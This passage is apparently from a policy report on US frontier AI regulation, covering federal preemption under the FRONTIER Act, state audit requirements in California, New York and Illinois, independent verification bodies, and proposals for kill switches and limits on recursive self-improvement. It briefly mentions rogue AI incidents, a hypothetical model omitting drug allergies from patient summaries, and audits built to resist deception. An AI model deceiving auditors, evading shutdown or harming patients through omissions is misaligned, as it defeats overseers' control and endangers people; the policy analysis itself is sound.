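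The federal duties are also stronger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must pay for an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest must also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither the California report nor the amended RAISE Act includes.

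Whether SB 53 would survive depends partly on the meaning of "new" in the federal bill, which would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new" substantive obligations on developers. The word could cover only obligations created after the bill becomes law, but the sponsors read it more broadly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. It does not mention the working group or its report.

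As its sponsors read it, the bill would pass the test for catastrophic risks from the largest developers but not for some of the report's other concerns. For example, the invented company Ostrel would have no federal duties because its training run falls below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill also appears to stop states from imposing duties on Ostrel, because it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Federal officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary doesn't include a power to lower it, so the bill only partly matches the working group's advice to keep thresholds adaptable.

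Incident reporting raises a similar problem. Suppose California wanted to require Ostrel to report that its model had dropped drug allergies from patient summaries, which the report's approach would allow. Read literally, the bill would forbid this requirement because it blocks state reporting rules on any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The federal reporting duty covers only a short list of critical incidents, which would not normally include the missing allergies. California could probably still require the hospital to report them. A court might limit the clause to catastrophic risks because its heading refers to frontier AI, but the text does not make this clear.

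The preemption section has no delayed start, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports. California and New York might therefore have to stop enforcing their own reporting rules before the federal channel opened. This timing problem is easier to fix. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

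*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a related objection about audits, because a market of qualified auditors could take years to develop. In California and New York, that delay would matter less than a gap in incident reporting, since neither state requires audits now. ARI also criticises the lack of an end date and of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, but the sponsors dropped those provisions, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing is not among the three preempted subjects, but employees in states without such a law would gain no protection.

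#### The Senate talks and Trahan's revision

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on interviews with Senate aides and others close to the talks. Under the reported bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

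Such a law could protect people better than SB 53, which lets a developer that meets its disclosure and other duties release a dangerous model. But the negotiators had not published any text, and they still disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. They also planned to override state AI laws. The exchange might meet the working group's standard if the law overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk. A duty limited to catastrophes would not replace state rules on training data or everyday failures if the law overrode those too.

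On 19 November 2026, Trahan's office released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The wording will matter most in the preemption section, where tying the start date to the federal rules and limiting the definition to frontier developers would close two of the July bill's main gaps.

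## The national debate over transparency rules and independent audits

California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but neither state requires an independent body to check them. Since 2025, the national debate has therefore focused on whether published plans do much good by themselves and whether the law should also require outside audits.

### How national analysts place the report

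CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier models: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

CSIS discusses the California report by name in connection with third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection, but does not credit it with the four shared duties. It argues that the nine frameworks developed together because many of the same people worked on them. Bommasani, the report's other lead writer, was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's transparency rules. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired another part of the work on the code. Because the drafters had so much contact, a resemblance between two of these texts is weak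 evidence that one came from the other.

CSIS sees a more direct effect from SB 53. New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's text once it was final, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect". In an earlier analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the controversy over SB 1047 had already pushed several states away from liability and towards transparency. Carnegie has an interest in stressing the report's importance, so its account of a different cause is somewhat more credible.

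Singer and Cuéllar returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They write that the California report first outlined the "trust but verify" approach and that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The guide cites the report directly, but two of the report's leaders helped write the guide. SB 1047 had already combined safety plans with outside audits, so the approach was less new than Singer and colleagues suggest.

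John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right research institute, compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The working group had made a similar case for rules that produce evidence, but Bailey could have reached his view from the three statutes, so the similarity does not show that the group's report influenced him.

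Anthropic published its proposal in July 2025, the month after the report. According to CSIS, Anthropic offered it to legislators at any level of government, and it would apply only to the largest developers. The proposal includes the four common duties and protects whistleblowers. But it lacks the security measures found in the other eight frameworks, and the working group wanted developers to disclose their security practices. CSIS does not link the proposal to the report, and the evidence suggests they are only partly similar.

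### The case for disclosure and the objections to it

The working group argued that the public knew too little about frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. Developers averaged 47% for describing their models' risks, 31% for explaining how they reduced those risks, and 15% for reporting their models' effects after release.

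Those scores date from before any state required companies to publish a safety framework. They also measure openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully disclosing poor safeguards. CSIS cites later ratings that also assessed safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities that could help with large-scale attacks. SaferAI, which also rates developers, gave the best company 34% for risk management.

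SaferAI could make that judgement because companies had published their frameworks, which supports the working group's claim that outsiders will use what developers disclose. The low scores also suggest that publication had done little to raise standards. But companies were mostly acting voluntarily at the time, so the ratings do not show how they behave when a state can fine them for breaking their own commitments.

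#### Disclosure without accountability

In November 2025, as House Republican leaders considered preempting state laws through the defence bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used the California report's recommendations to criticise SB 53, the state law based on the report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the working group's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification.

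ARI objected that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the commitments in a framework. A large developer could comply while admitting that it makes almost no effort against catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a safety commitment by publishing a new policy, though it would have to justify the change, which would at least alert critics. A developer that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the act to reduce it.

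The working group had already accepted much of this argument. It described transparency as a means to accountability and said transparency often needs separate checks to work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 supplies those checks by empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI replies that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI describes the enacted law more accurately, because legislators removed the audits that would have made checking routine.

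ARI also went further than the report. It wanted a federal agency to set minimum safety standards and have emergency powers. It also praised the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases, a provision New York later repealed.

Experience in Europe also raises doubts about whether companies will disclose what the law requires. The EU's AI Act already obliges frontier developers to report serious incidents, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. LawAI thinks this may be partly because of uncertainty over which incidents must be reported. That supports the working group's advice to define reportable harms tightly, though a tight definition can leave out incidents that regulators would want to know about.

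#### Compelled speech, security and trade secrets

The First Amendment objection, which CDT had raised about the draft, depends on what a law makes companies say. American courts generally let governments require companies to state facts about a product more readily than opinions. That an outside firm tested a model for four days is a fact, while an estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and a company might object to publishing it. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers describe their own methods, but that freedom also allows the weak frameworks that worry ARI.

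Security and trade secrets present a more practical difficulty. If the invented company Ostrel published the exact requests that defeat its safety filter, it would help attackers. Under the working group's approach, such details would go to an agency or auditor instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) bases its case for audits on this problem. It argues that public transparency cannot settle whether a system is trustworthy, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

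This answers the objection about secrecy well, but journalists and academics would no longer see the most important evidence and would have to trust the auditor's conclusions. The auditor's independence therefore matters a great deal.

### Independent audits in the state laws

Before the California report, mandatory audits had already appeared in SB 1047 and in the Illinois and New York bills that the working group cited. The group supported independent checking but focused on protecting outside researchers rather than requiring companies to hire auditors. Since then, legislators have repeatedly added audit requirements to bills and removed them.

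| Measure | Provision on outside audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Annual audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Annual audits in an early version, later dropped | Law; large developers disclose any role for outside evaluators |
| SB 53, California | Annual audits from 2030, added in July 2025 and dropped by September | Law; large developers disclose any role for outside evaluators |
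| S. 2630, Massachusetts | Optional, with the same kind of disclosure | Pending in mid-2026 |
| HB 4668, Michigan | Required | Pending in mid-2026, and not close to approval |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audits from 2028 | Law since July 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Voluntary, by verifiers that the state approves | Law since 2026 |

The report's influence is clearest in SB 53's audit requirement, which the Assembly committee based on the report but which was later dropped. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS also reports fierce opposition to New York's audit requirement and expects that Michigan's could also be dropped.

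#### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois kept its audit requirement. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to pay for an annual audit by qualified outsiders and sets rules on auditors' access to information, record-keeping and the publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill's wording, compares the auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances.

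SB 315 also goes beyond California on whistleblowers. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give monthly updates to the employee who made a report and send quarterly summaries to their officers and directors.

Both changes bring Illinois closer to the working group's approach, but they are not evidence that legislators took them from the report, since Illinois had been considering audits before June 2025. The report more plausibly influenced the parts of SB 315 that resemble SB 53, such as published frameworks and incident reports.

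CSIS warns that the Illinois law could discourage some outside researchers because it places duties on evaluators as well as developers, with possible penalties for evaluators who fail to meet them. A large accounting firm can manage that risk more easily than a university team. The working group had wanted to free independent researchers from legal threats, but this law could expose them to new ones.

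#### California's voluntary scheme

California returned to the subject in 2026 with two laws. One of them, SB 813, lets organisations apply to become state-approved "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. Hiring one may help a developer in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if someone later sues over harm from the developer's AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027.

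The second law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. The Transparency Coalition says the law bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Depending on how officials interpret "audit", this restriction could also affect academics who test models without a company's invitation.

Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia ordered a study of whether verifiers would be useful, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

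#### Who chooses the auditor, and what the audit covers

Kalkar and colleagues argue that these schemes are advancing faster than the institutions they need. Outside evaluation now happens mostly when a developer agrees to it or pays for it, and developers have restricted evaluators' access and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disputes soon followed over what those evaluators may publish.

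One remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the government accredit verifiers and eventually assign one to each type of risk. An auditor would then have less reason to be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again. But the government would need enough expert staff to supervise the system, and the auditors would need funding that developers did not control.

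If an independent auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass every year. ARI therefore wants binding standards as well as audits.

The Illinois audits also concern catastrophic risk, so they would be unlikely to catch a model that left drug allergies out of patient summaries. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine AI systems where people use them, because the same model may be harmless for drafting emails and risky for screening job applicants. That would address more of the everyday harms that the working group wanted to record, but it would require many more audits, including audits of businesses that use the model but did not build it.

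### Calls to go beyond disclosure

By the autumn of 2026, several politicians and companies wanted governments to do more than check what developers disclosed. The case for this had grown stronger in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS approved of the decision but noted that no authority could have required it. Another company might have released a similar model.

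Newsom's position changed most visibly. In September, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI systems, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He asked for recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and "kill switches" to shut models down. Months earlier, CSIS had concluded that the kill switch had lost support.

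On 18 November Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, minimum safety standards, power for the state to shut down AI in an emergency, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes him on "showing the country what responsible leadership looks like". Mandatory oversight would supply much of the verification that SB 53 lacks. The shutdown power and the cap go well beyond the working group's recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to carry the plan forward.

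Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal for federal legislation that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The outside testing resembles what the working group advised, but the group did not propose a power to block training. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, though that does not show that the plan drew on the report.

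Others want the government to decide whether a model can be released to the public. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist research group Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting, as the United States already requires for other products that affect health and safety. The paper concedes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be central to such a system, lacks staff and money.

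The White House and leading developers instead agreed on a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls this form of self-regulation largely a positive step. It can begin sooner than a statute and change more easily, but it leaves the public relying on developers to keep their promises, the weakness that "trust but verify" was meant to correct.

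Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how officials would define recursive self-improvement. A rule might cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve part of the training process, or only a system that runs its own experiments and selects the best results. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria for judging a model safe enough to help build its successor. A disclosure law can leave some of these judgements to developers, but a law that blocks training must settle them.

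Critics also say that stricter rules would protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) argues that high compliance costs can form a "protective moat" that keeps new competitors out, though it does not discuss AI. Bommasani and colleagues also warned against burdensome requirements "that unfairly support incumbent players".

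High thresholds partly address this objection. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, since companies often keep their training compute secret, but few start-ups would come near the threshold. A waiting period after each major advance would also affect the leading developers first and might let their rivals catch up.

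Exempting small companies would not prevent large ones from influencing the rules or the people who enforce them. A few frontier developers would be the verifiers' main customers, and they have most of the expertise needed to write the tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to separate those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out.
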